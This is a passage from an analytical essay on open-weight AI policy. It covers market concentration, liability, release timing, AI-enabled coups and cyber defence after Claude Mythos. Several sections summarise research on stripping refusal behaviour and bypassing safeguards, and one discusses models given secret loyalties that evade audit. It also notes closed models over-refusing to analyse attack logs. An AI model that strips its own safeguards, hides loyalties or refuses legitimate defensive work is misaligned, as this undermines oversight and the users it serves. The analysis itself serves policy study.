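
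People also delegate all the time without losing power. A minister relies on civil servants, and a passenger relies on an autopilot and a pilot. Keeping power depends on somebody being able to overrule or replace the system. DoorDash expected that it could replace its Chinese models within months, but an institution that had dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work might need years. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest for institutions that can no longer overrule or replace their systems, and weakest where people keep practising the work themselves.

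There is little direct evidence either way, partly because the early stages would look like ordinary automation. Stricter supervision of small labs would not solve the problem, since an institution could just as easily hand over its decisions to a well-regulated company. Unsupervised developers could still speed up the handover by making it cheaper, and an institution that relied on them would find it harder to learn why a system made a particular decision.

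### Do large companies answer for more?

A company can be well known without being accountable. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. ABC News reports that OpenAI accused them of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

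Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has most of the evidence. The company may have enforced a reasonable confidentiality rule. But if Korbak's account is right, staff at other labs will hesitate to speak frankly to an evaluator. Either way, the arrangement has a weakness, because an evaluator working inside a company depends on employees the company can dismiss.

The dispute suggests that even a famous company can be hard to hold to account, but it doesn't show that small or hidden developers are more accountable. The researchers could address their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and METR had already published its report on the Hugging Face break-in. A three-person lab might have neither oversight groups nor an outside evaluator, and if it fired someone for raising a concern, the public would probably never hear of it.

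### Shared failures and the freedom to leave

A better argument for having many developers is that institutions that all use the same model can all fail at once. Nearly all the agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues relied on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. An outage, a price rise or a faulty update at one company could therefore affect many products together. (Staufer and colleagues note one advantage, which is that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models.)

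Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to decide which patients to see first, and any model has a 1 per cent chance each year of developing a serious fault. On average, one hospital a year will have a faulty model, however many suppliers there are. If all the hospitals use one model, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that all 100 fail together. If each uses an independent model, there is a 63 per cent chance each year that at least one has a fault, but only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that more than five do. A country can cope with a few failures much more easily than with 100, because working hospitals nearby can take the patients.

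This works only if the models are independent. If the 100 hospitals buy from 100 suppliers, but each supplier adapted one of five base models, a fault in one base model could affect 20 hospitals. The chance of at least one such fault is nearly 5 per cent a year. Most small developers start from weights released by about half a dozen labs, so having many suppliers can give much less protection than it appears to.

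Customers who have several suppliers can also hold a bad one accountable without going to court, by leaving it. Nine of the 30 agents in the survey explicitly let customers choose between model providers. But the nurse was not a customer of the agent that rejected her, nor was Shambaugh a customer of MJ Rathbun, so other people's ability to switch suppliers does little for people in their position.

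### Insurance and liability for hosts

Compulsory insurance could restore some of the incentive that a judgment-proof firm lacks. In the earlier example, an insurer covering the full $1 billion would need to charge about $1 million a year. If the testing programme halved the risk, the fair premium would fall to $500,000, so the firm would gain $300,000 a year by spending $200,000 on testing. The insurance has to be compulsory because a firm that expects to lose only $30,000 would not choose to pay $1 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites evidence from environmental law that such mandates can improve outcomes.

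An insurer must be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. If it can't, both pay the same premium and neither can lower it by testing. Insurers have little past experience of AI disasters, and policyholders that rely on the same model could all make claims at once. Capping payouts would make the risk easier to insure, but victims would bear any losses above the cap.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent to propose that frontier developers be liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, up to a limit, and be required to carry insurance. It cites research suggesting that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. That is a reasonable assumption for a closed model, but a lab that publishes its weights can't monitor or correct what others do with them. The paper also accepts that liability would make it harder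 for new firms to enter, arguing that the industry tends towards monopoly anyway. That argument is weaker now that a dozen or so labs are within a year of the leaders.

Volunteers and pseudonymous developers would not buy insurance. Hosts are easier to find and often have more money, so lawmakers could make them share the liability. This makes the most sense for a company that runs a model on its own servers, because it can keep records, check who its customers are and cut off an agent after a complaint. The operator of a website that only stores weights for download can't see how people use them. It could help most by removing any model it knows to be dangerous and keeping what information it has about who uploaded it.

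Full liability could make hosts too cautious. Suppose a host earns $50 a month from a small developer and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of owing $1 million for something the developer's agent does. Its expected liability is $100 a month, so it would drop the developer even if the agent were worth thousands to its users. Holding hosts liable only if they ignore a credible warning or fail to keep basic records would avoid much of this excess caution.

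Such a rule might have helped Shambaugh, since each company whose model the agent used could have cut off the agent's access and given a court its customer's details. If an operator runs a private copy of a model on their own computer, the victim has no model host to complain to and must trace the operator through whatever else the agent used, such as a website, an email account or a payment.

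## What is gained when many independent developers compete?

A company that doesn't need the very best model can now pay much less for a good one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. Open-weight models there cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores.

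The gap is large partly because the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it, whereas anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model and charge for access. The number of companies selling access to models through OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, and some open-weight models had more than 20 sellers. A seller that raises its price can quickly lose customers to another offering the same model. The number of organisations with models on sale also grew, from 43 to 85, and most of the newcomers specialised in open weights.

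### How much of the market do three companies hold?

Supporters of open weights often say that three providers account for about 88 per cent of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces. The figure appears in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for the open-weight lab Reflection. Kostanyan warns that this concentration lets a few firms set prices and terms for everyone else.

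The number is the sum of Anthropic's 40 per cent, OpenAI's 27 and Google's 21 in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 about which models handled their work, weighted the answers by the scale of each business, and compared the results with published finances. The shares are therefore estimates of American spending. Menlo also owns stakes in Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has a financial interest in how this market looks.

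The figure is now out of date, and the true share is higher. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts Anthropic at 55 per cent, OpenAI at 31 and Google at 9, a total of 95 per cent. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The US merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. On Menlo's figures, the three companies alone contributed 2,770 points in 2025 and 4,067 in 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) had reported a fall from 4,558 to 2,086 on different data, and concluded that the market was correcting itself. That conclusion looks premature given Menlo's newer survey.

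Open-weight models have gained much more ground in use than in revenue.

| Customers | Date | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies in Menlo's surveys | September 2025 | 11% | 6% |
| | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Databricks customers | July 2026 | 7.3% | |
| | November 2026 | 30.9% | |
| Vercel customers | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

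*Figures from Menlo Ventures and the sources named below.*

The Databricks figures come from *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). Vercel's June figures come from its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), and its August figures from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). The share on Vercel was above 70 per cent by October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). Both companies run gateways, which pass a customer's requests to whichever model the customer chooses. Their customers can switch models easily, so they probably move faster than the average business.

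Open models' share of spending is small partly because they are cheap. 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that Menlo found average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. If open models handle 19 per cent of tokens at those prices, they earn 4 per cent of the money, the same share Menlo reports.

### Why don't more customers switch?

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by moving to open models that score at least as well as the closed ones they use. Eastwood explains in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that they extrapolated from OpenRouter data, and OpenRouter handles about 1 per cent of global spending on running models. They left out the cost of switching, which can be high for a business that has built its software around one supplier. Nagle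 is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

Customers may also know something about the models that test scores don't measure. *State of AI* (2026) found, again on OpenRouter, that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. Reliability or habit could explain this. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models still sent over 90 per cent of their work to one of them. In mid-2025, BigDATAwire reported Menlo's finding that only 11 per cent of teams had changed provider in the past year. The $25 billion figure was probably too high for the 2025 market, though the market has since grown about fivefold.

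Competition may benefit even customers who never switch developers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that closed developers cut prices measurably after each major open release, but AI prices were falling fast throughout, so it is hard to know how much of each cut the release caused. The same paper warns that the gains could be limited to cheaper models, leaving the strongest reasoning systems to the richest customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer who put an hour of assisted coding at about $10 on a leading American model and under 50 cents on DeepSeek. That is a large saving, but only for people who don't need the best model.

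The open-weight market is concentrated too. According to 岳, Chinese models take 89 per cent of American companies' spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone takes 61 per cent. The squared shares of Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and Meta's Llama add up to 4,125, about the same as for the three closed leaders. This concentration matters less than it would for closed models, because Moonshot can't raise the price of weights that other companies already host, though it could withhold the weights of its next model.

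### Who makes the case for openness?

The highest adoption figures come from a Linux Foundation study commissioned by Meta, which has a product to promote. Meta advertised the study in *New research*, a paid message on Axios. The Linux Foundation's summary, *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, reports that 89 per cent of organisations that have adopted AI use open-source AI in some form, and that 63 per cent of companies use open models. These figures are compatible with Menlo's much lower ones, because they count a firm that uses an open model for one small task the same as a firm that uses only open models.

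Companies have also changed their positions on openness as their prospects changed. Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward" in July 2024, when Llama was the leading open family, but wrote a year later that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness, and the company published its gpt-oss weights that August. Mistral became known for open weights, kept its first Large model closed in February 2024, and released Large 3 under a free licence in December 2025. Nvidia's position has been steadier, as one would expect of a company that sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model.

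Their arguments could still be right, and closed developers have as much money at stake. But these financial interests are a reason to give more weight to the price data than to the surveys and open letters.

### New ideas and independent research

Competition can also change what gets invented. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that large firms spend more on research but tend to improve products they already sell, while small firms have more reason to try something that would disrupt the market. Its main example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, which invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but kept them off the market for fear of harming its own business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement required AT&T to license all its patents, more than 7,800 of them,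 for free. Outside telecommunications, invention that built on those patents rose by 15 per cent.

Corrigan worries that American AI is becoming a "digital monoculture", in which a few rich companies all build ever-larger language models and share blind spots. The neolabs pursuing other methods are the obvious remedy.

But too much competition can discourage research. Corrigan cites a well-known finding that innovation first rises with competition and then falls, because thin profits leave less to invest and rivals copy whatever succeeds. AT&T could afford to fund basic science at Bell Labs partly because it was a monopoly. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes theoretical work in which knowledge leaked from an open model helps rivals and so reduces investment.

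*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) examines what happens when a government forces a leading developer to be more open. If the leader was keeping a rival out by sharing too little, the rule lets the rival in and ends monopoly pricing. In the paper's worked example, this gain exceeds the rival's cost of entry. If the leader was already holding its price down to deter the rival, customers gain less, and the cost of entry can leave society worse off. Neither paper settles how much openness is best, but both give good reason to doubt that more is always better.

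The evidence for outside scrutiny is more concrete. Some experiments require access to a model's weights, which a company's website doesn't provide. In one such experiment in 2024, Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that a single pattern in each model's internal calculations largely controlled whether it refused a request. When they removed the pattern, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. The result showed how shallow the usual safety training was, which is useful to know for both open and closed models.

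Researchers have also used public weights to find faults in closed products. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open models to calculate strings of odd characters that made those models answer questions they would normally refuse. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The tampering tests in *TamperBench* also required models that outsiders could alter.

The same results also teach people how to strip out safeguards. Researchers could have learned most of this from models well behind the frontier, so most of the benefit does not depend on publishing the newest weights. METR's work inside Anthropic suggests that supervised access can provide some of the rest, but the company decides who gets that access, and a student with an unfashionable idea is unlikely to be chosen.

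Downloadable weights also leave a lot hidden. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Researchers can see what such a model does but often can't trace its behaviour to what it learned from. Still, they have even less to work with when they study the most capable systems, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds are the least transparent.

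### When a supplier says no

A customer who rents a model can lose access to it at short notice. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding company, had to Claude, with less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the firm. That September it barred businesses under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Anthropic may have had good reasons in both cases, but the customers had no say in the decisions. A model's refusals can be as disruptive as losing access. Kostanyan recounts that when Hugging Face was investigating the July break-in, leading closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, so its staff used GLM-5.2 instead.

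Access to a model through more than one host protects customers from ordinary breakdowns, and this doesn't require open weights. If each of two hosts is down 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, a customer of one host loses about 88 hours a year, while a customer who can use either loses less than an hour. Anthropic already sells Claude, a closed model, through several cloud companies. But using several clouds doesn't protect customers from a closed model's developer, who can withdraw it from all of them at once.

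A downloaded model is safe from that, but it stays as it was on the day of release unless somebody improves it, and its users have to install any fix themselves. Few companies are equipped for this. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports Menlo's finding that only 10 per cent of AI developers train their models further, and that 91 per cent of those depend on outside partners. A government can also interfere with open models. Mozilla's Krikorian notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it. A ban would not erase existing copies, but law-abiding users such as hospitals would have to stop using them.

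### Languages and countries that the leaders neglect

Some useful models will never interest a large company. Krikorian describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. In *Openness in AI development* (2026), Franco Giandana Gigena of the digital-rights group Access Now presents similar initiatives as ways to give people more say over the AI they use.

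The New Zealand broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. The project therefore values independence more than openness. The two can conflict, because anyone who publishes everything also gives it to the companies they wanted to be independent of.

These projects are good evidence that small developers do things that big ones won't. They are weaker evidence for publishing frontier weights, because a model that recognises leaf disease on a phone poses none of the risks that concern frontier regulators and falls far below every compute threshold now in force.

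A state that wants a strong general assistant in its own language has a harder choice. Switzerland's largest model, Apertus, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Kimi K2.5 took about as much computation, yet Apertus was never close to the leading models. Most states would do better to adapt a follower's weights, as Gomes recommends. But they would then depend on a Chinese lab's willingness to publish the next version, and might inherit its censorship. They would also still need chips, and Stanford HAI notes that a single foundry in Taiwan makes almost all the leading ones. Open weights give a small country valuable control over its data and the model it already has, but leave it far from independent.

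### The argument from power

Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence gradually, without anyone planning it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn of a deliberate and much faster loss. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy if AI can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. The systems they have in mind surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can operate robots capable of replacing soldiers.

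A head of state could staff the army and civil service with AI that obeys only the head of state. A company executive could give AI systems a secret loyalty and have each generation build it into the next, until these systems were running parts of the government without anyone else knowing about the loyalty. Executives or officials could also keep the best systems for themselves. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so if AI became as efficient as a brain, that company could run between a million and ten billion workers of human ability, whereas past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. The company could also build these workers so that none would go on strike or leak documents.

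The danger is greatest if one project is far ahead. Outsiders would lack the skill to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and the government and army would depend on one supplier, so a single compromised model could be in use throughout both. Several projects of similar ability could inspect one another's work, and their systems could monitor one another in sensitive jobs. Rivals also have a commercial reason to sell their best models, while a monopoly could afford to keep them private.

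Davidson and colleagues think the number of frontier projects is more likely to shrink than grow. Costs at the frontier rise about 2.5-fold a year, the first lab to automate its own research might get far ahead of the others, and a government might merge the labs for security. They acknowledge evidence against this, since only four groups trained the most expensive models of their time between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since.

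Limiting AI development to one closely guarded project would solve much of the problem of reckless small labs, but it would also make tyranny much easier. This is a serious argument for having many developers, and people who worry about proliferation sometimes pass over it too quickly.

### Would more labs prevent a seizure of power?

More labs would help only if their abilities were close to the leader's. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after AI fully takes over AI research. In that case, a lab four months behind the leader would be three years behind in ability. It could not audit the leader, just as someone with GPT-2 could not have audited ChatGPT. The current lag of four to seven months is reassuring only while progress stays near its present speed.

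Having the same weights is not enough either, because an opposition party with a thousandth of the leader's chips could run only a thousandth as many copies. Corrigan lists four things that the big technology companies can use against smaller rivals: computing power, data, access to models, and distribution channels. A lab that rents its chips from one of those companies is independent only as long as that company allows it, which anyone planning to seize power would probably realize.

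Location also matters, because most of the followers are in China. A strong Moonshot might limit what an American government could do abroad, but it can't take part in the domestic checks on a president or chief executive. American courts, journalists and legislators could still get some help from its published models.

More labs also means more people who could try to seize power. Suppose *n* labs each have a probability *p* of a leader who makes an attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. When *p* is small, the chance of a successful takeover is roughly *npq*, so having *n* labs is safer than having one only if competition reduces *q* by more than a factor of *n*. To take invented numbers, if *p* is 1 per cent and an attempt by a sole lab would succeed 80 per cent of the time, the risk is 0.8 per cent. With five labs, the risk is lower only if rivals bring the success rate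 below 16 per cent. Five evenly matched labs might do that. One leader with four distant followers probably would not, although the followers' own chances of success would also be lower.

Competition can even weaken developers' resistance to government demands. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Whatever the merits of that dispute, a government with several suppliers can look for one that will agree. Having many developers protects against abuse if the abuser needs all of them to cooperate, but makes abuse easier if one is enough.

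Davidson and colleagues recommend different levels of access for different AI capabilities. They want several government bodies to oversee military AI, with no wide release. They would give hacking capabilities first to people who protect critical systems, and open AI research capabilities to a lab's staff and auditors so that executives can't hide a secret loyalty in a model. Strategic advice should usually be available to everyone. They also grant that a single project could reduce racing and make theft harder. Their argument supports a handful of strong labs that many institutions can inspect much more than it supports a thousand weak labs that nobody can inspect.

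### Which gains depend on escaping supervision?

Most critics of proliferation do not object to competition among labs that a regulator can inspect. Amodei's proposal would apply the same tests to open and closed models and let developers publish the weights of models that passed. Under such a rule, OpenRouter's 90 sellers could still undercut one another, and researchers could still study models of last year's ability. The broadcaster in New Zealand would be unaffected. The expense of testing might still discourage small developers near the frontier, but that is a separate objection to how governments write the rules.

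Price competition, however, is harder to separate from the lack of oversight, because American buyers get most of their cheap alternatives from Chinese labs that American and European officials can't effectively supervise. If those governments shut out every lab that refused inspection, buyers could lose suppliers that now account for 89 per cent of spending on open models, at least until Amazon, Mistral, Reflection and others filled the gap. Officials could preserve more price competition by supervising the companies that host Chinese models in their own countries, since those hosts also compete on price.

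The hardest case is a government that abuses its power over labs. If it can inspect and block every lab, it can also favour its friends and punish a company that refuses an order. Davidson and colleagues propose dividing oversight among the executive, legislators of all major parties, courts and outside experts, which should work as long as those institutions are independent. If they lose that independence, a model that no official can revoke becomes valuable to journalists and dissidents, although the inability to revoke it also makes it dangerous in the hands of a terrorist.

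Dissidents can already download models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The protection these models provide will weaken if governments acquire much better systems. That is some reason to keep publishing new weights, but a poor reason to publish a model before anyone has tested what it can do.

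## Does holding a model back slow attackers more than defenders?

Developers who withhold a powerful model usually hope to keep it from attackers while defenders prepare. But withholding also keeps it from most defenders, and some attackers can get something similar elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns this problem into a calculation based on how long each group would have to wait for a substitute, another model good enough for the same job.

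Commey considers three groups. Skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model's weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Scattered defenders are the many software maintainers, small companies and public bodies that protect their own systems, and they often cannot get a model in these ways. Opportunists would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

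### What release adds for each group

Suppose a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year. Its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the developer publishes the weights, the group gets the capability immediately. Release only makes a difference if the group would otherwise still be waiting, so the expected capability it adds at time *t* is

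*q* · e^(−λ*t*),

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates and sets *q* to 1 for everyone.

| | Rate λ | Average wait | Added after 1 year | Added after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled adversaries | 0.95 | 13 months | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Scattered defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunists | About 0 | No substitute | About 1 | About 1 |

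Release helps defenders more than skilled adversaries here, because the adversaries are more likely to have found a substitute without it. But Commey assumed these rates, and nobody has measured them. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, then after a year release would add 0.22 for defenders and 0.82 for adversaries. Releasing a model that was much more useful for attack than for defence could also favour adversaries, even if they found substitutes faster than defenders did.

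AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking. This is the time between two releases, so it doesn't show how long attackers or defenders then take to get the later model running. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which a state agency can probably obtain more easily than a small hospital can.

### How opportunists can reverse the verdict

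Opportunists gain almost the full value of the model, so a small amount of harm from each of them can outweigh the defenders' advantage. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm when defenders have it as it causes when skilled adversaries have it. At Commey's rates, the defenders' gain exceeds the adversaries' by at most 0.11, a peak reached after one year. Release therefore does more harm than good if a unit of capability causes more than 11 per cent as much harm when opportunists have it as when skilled adversaries do.

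If each unit prevents three times as much harm as it causes, release would still prevent slightly more harm than it causes after a year (1.49 units against 1.39), even if opportunists were as damaging per unit as skilled adversaries. These figures leave out any extra harm from being unable to recall the weights.

Assuming that opportunists never find a substitute underestimates their chances when follower labs keep publishing strong models. Everyone can download a new open-weight model on the same day, however skilled they are. Commey treats each group's wait as independent, so the calculation can't represent a release that ends every group's wait at once. If a comparable open-weight model will appear in five months whatever the first developer does, withholding delays all three groups by at most five months. The benefit then depends on what defenders do with that time.

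Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that researchers should not excuse a publication on the grounds that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If six follower labs each publish because they expect another to do so, their shared expectation causes the release. This advice works best for labs that can coordinate, because a lab achieves much less by holding back alone when its rivals will certainly publish anyway.

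### A head start for selected defenders

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later. This gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before skilled adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and the early-access window lasts τ years, the chance that they succeed is

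μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The first part is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries with no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

With μ = 2, defenders need six months on average. If λ is 0.95 and there is no deadline, they would beat the adversaries 68 per cent of the time. There is a 77 per cent chance that at least one side finishes within a six-month window, so the defenders' chance of finishing first within that window is 0.68 × 0.77, or about 52 per cent.

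Doubling the window to a year raises this to 64 per cent. Doubling the defenders' speed instead raises it to 74 per cent, so a developer may do more good by helping defenders install fixes than by giving them extra time. At the original rates, a two-week window like the one Z.ai allowed before publishing GLM-5.3's weights would succeed only 7 per cent of the time.

Long windows can also fail. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months, a one-year window has an 11 per cent chance of success, and a longer window would barely improve that chance. These figures are for one typical organisation, so the overall benefit also depends on how many organisations receive the model.

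### When each release policy wins

Commey combines these effects with the wider benefits of access and compares four policies. To see how the best policy varies, Commey tests 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the rates above, the amount of misuse and the harm from an irreversible release.

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations in which it wins |
|---|---|---|
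| Open weights with few restrictions | Very little opportunistic misuse | 6.8% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | Moderate misuse, and many defenders who add real protection | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | More misuse, but wide access is still valuable | 31.3% |
| Permanent controlled access | Severe misuse, and adversaries who are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |

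*Results from Commey.*

These shares depend on which values Commey chose to test, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control wins 32.3 per cent of the time with a wider range of values, almost as often as safeguarded open weights, but only 7.7 per cent with a narrower range. In Commey's starting values, safeguarded open weights also produce about four times as much general benefit a year as controlled access. That benefit includes gains in privacy, competition and local control. The tests change the size of this advantage but never reverse it, so anyone who doubts those gains has reason to put less weight on the high score for openness.

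The case for default safeguards also needs evidence. Commey assumes, as starting values, that these safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders' work 13 per cent less effective. In simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Some casual users would give up at the first refusal, so these rates don't measure how many people the safeguards deter. They suggest that a moderately persistent person could get round the safeguards.

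Commey suggests that hosts improve controlled access by creating an emergency mode for identified security teams, to avoid refusals like those Hugging Face met while investigating its July break-in. Each case would have a separate workspace and records that nobody can secretly alter. This would reduce the harm that restrictions do to defenders without giving everyone the weights.

### GPT-2 and the argument about software flaws

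In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and product reviews, so it first published only a small version with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that waiting between versions allowed time to study the risks and benefits of each. By August, OpenAI had published a version with 774 million parameters. It planned to publish the largest version next, but said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could change that plan.

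OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November, 264 days after the announcement. Two master's students at Brown University had already built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and admitted that motivated people could replicate such models without a release. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual approach in MIT Technology Review but doubted that it justified "all the fanfare". GPT-2 was probably too weak to cause great harm under any policy, so we can learn little from the episode about withholding a dangerous model.

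Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and publish the details later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the normal delay as 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch is available if that comes sooner. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, thought OpenAI's delay of several months compared badly with software disclosure, where the delay is often only about a month.

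Publishing software flaws often helps defenders, because attackers can find many of them independently and publication encourages programmers to fix the code. A patch is usually quick to write and removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of users.

Shevlane and Dafoe show how this reasoning can fail outside software. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because fully fixing the problem meant replacing the master-key system in every affected building. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would be worse, since it would help someone make a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter.

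A report of a single software flaw tells defenders what to repair, but an AI model that is good at hacking can find thousands of flaws, and defenders must repair each one separately. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) acknowledges that openness often favours defence in ordinary software, but tentatively predicts that it will favour attackers more as AI models become more capable.

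### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, and gave selected defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
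|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announced access for about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 21 August | Anthropic's business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code |
| End of August | Anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had similar skill at building exploits |
| November | Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's new network tests |

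Selected defenders had just under five months before a comparable open-weight model arrived. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models in this class within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight model in this class arrived less than three months later.

Companies that could fix their own code had impressive early results. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

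Volunteers who maintain open-source software had a harder time. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched only 75 (14 per cent). Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. It notes that the 90-day period had not ended and that it had probably missed some patches. But some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Finding flaws had become easy, but there were now too few people to check and repair them.

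Early access also reached few organisations, roughly 200 by June. Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai similarly argued for releasing GLM-5.3 so that open-source developers and small security teams, not just a few closed companies, would have such tools.

The gap in protection was smaller than the gap in access because a single fix by Microsoft or Mozilla protects everyone who installs it. Excluded defenders also had other tools. Axios noted in June that researchers could find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and Anthropic's customers had used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In Commey's terms, these tools were partial substitutes, so publishing Mythos would have added less to these defenders' abilities.

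Anthropic later found a way to widen access without giving users direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and give users only the result, such as a suggested patch. Users can't ask these products to write an attack. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits to organisations securing open-source software. These measures came only a week before the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so they would have helped more if they had been ready in April.

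It is hard to say how much damage the restriction prevented. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released openly in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been available for over a month without much visible harm. In late October, after a wave of critical flaw disclosures that people called "Black October", he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it.

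GLM-5.3's quiet first month is weak evidence about April, because defenders had already spent nearly five months repairing software when it arrived. The October disclosures do not settle the matter either, because a disclosed flaw may mean that attackers are gaining an advantage or that defenders found the problem before anybody used it.

### Published fixes can help attackers

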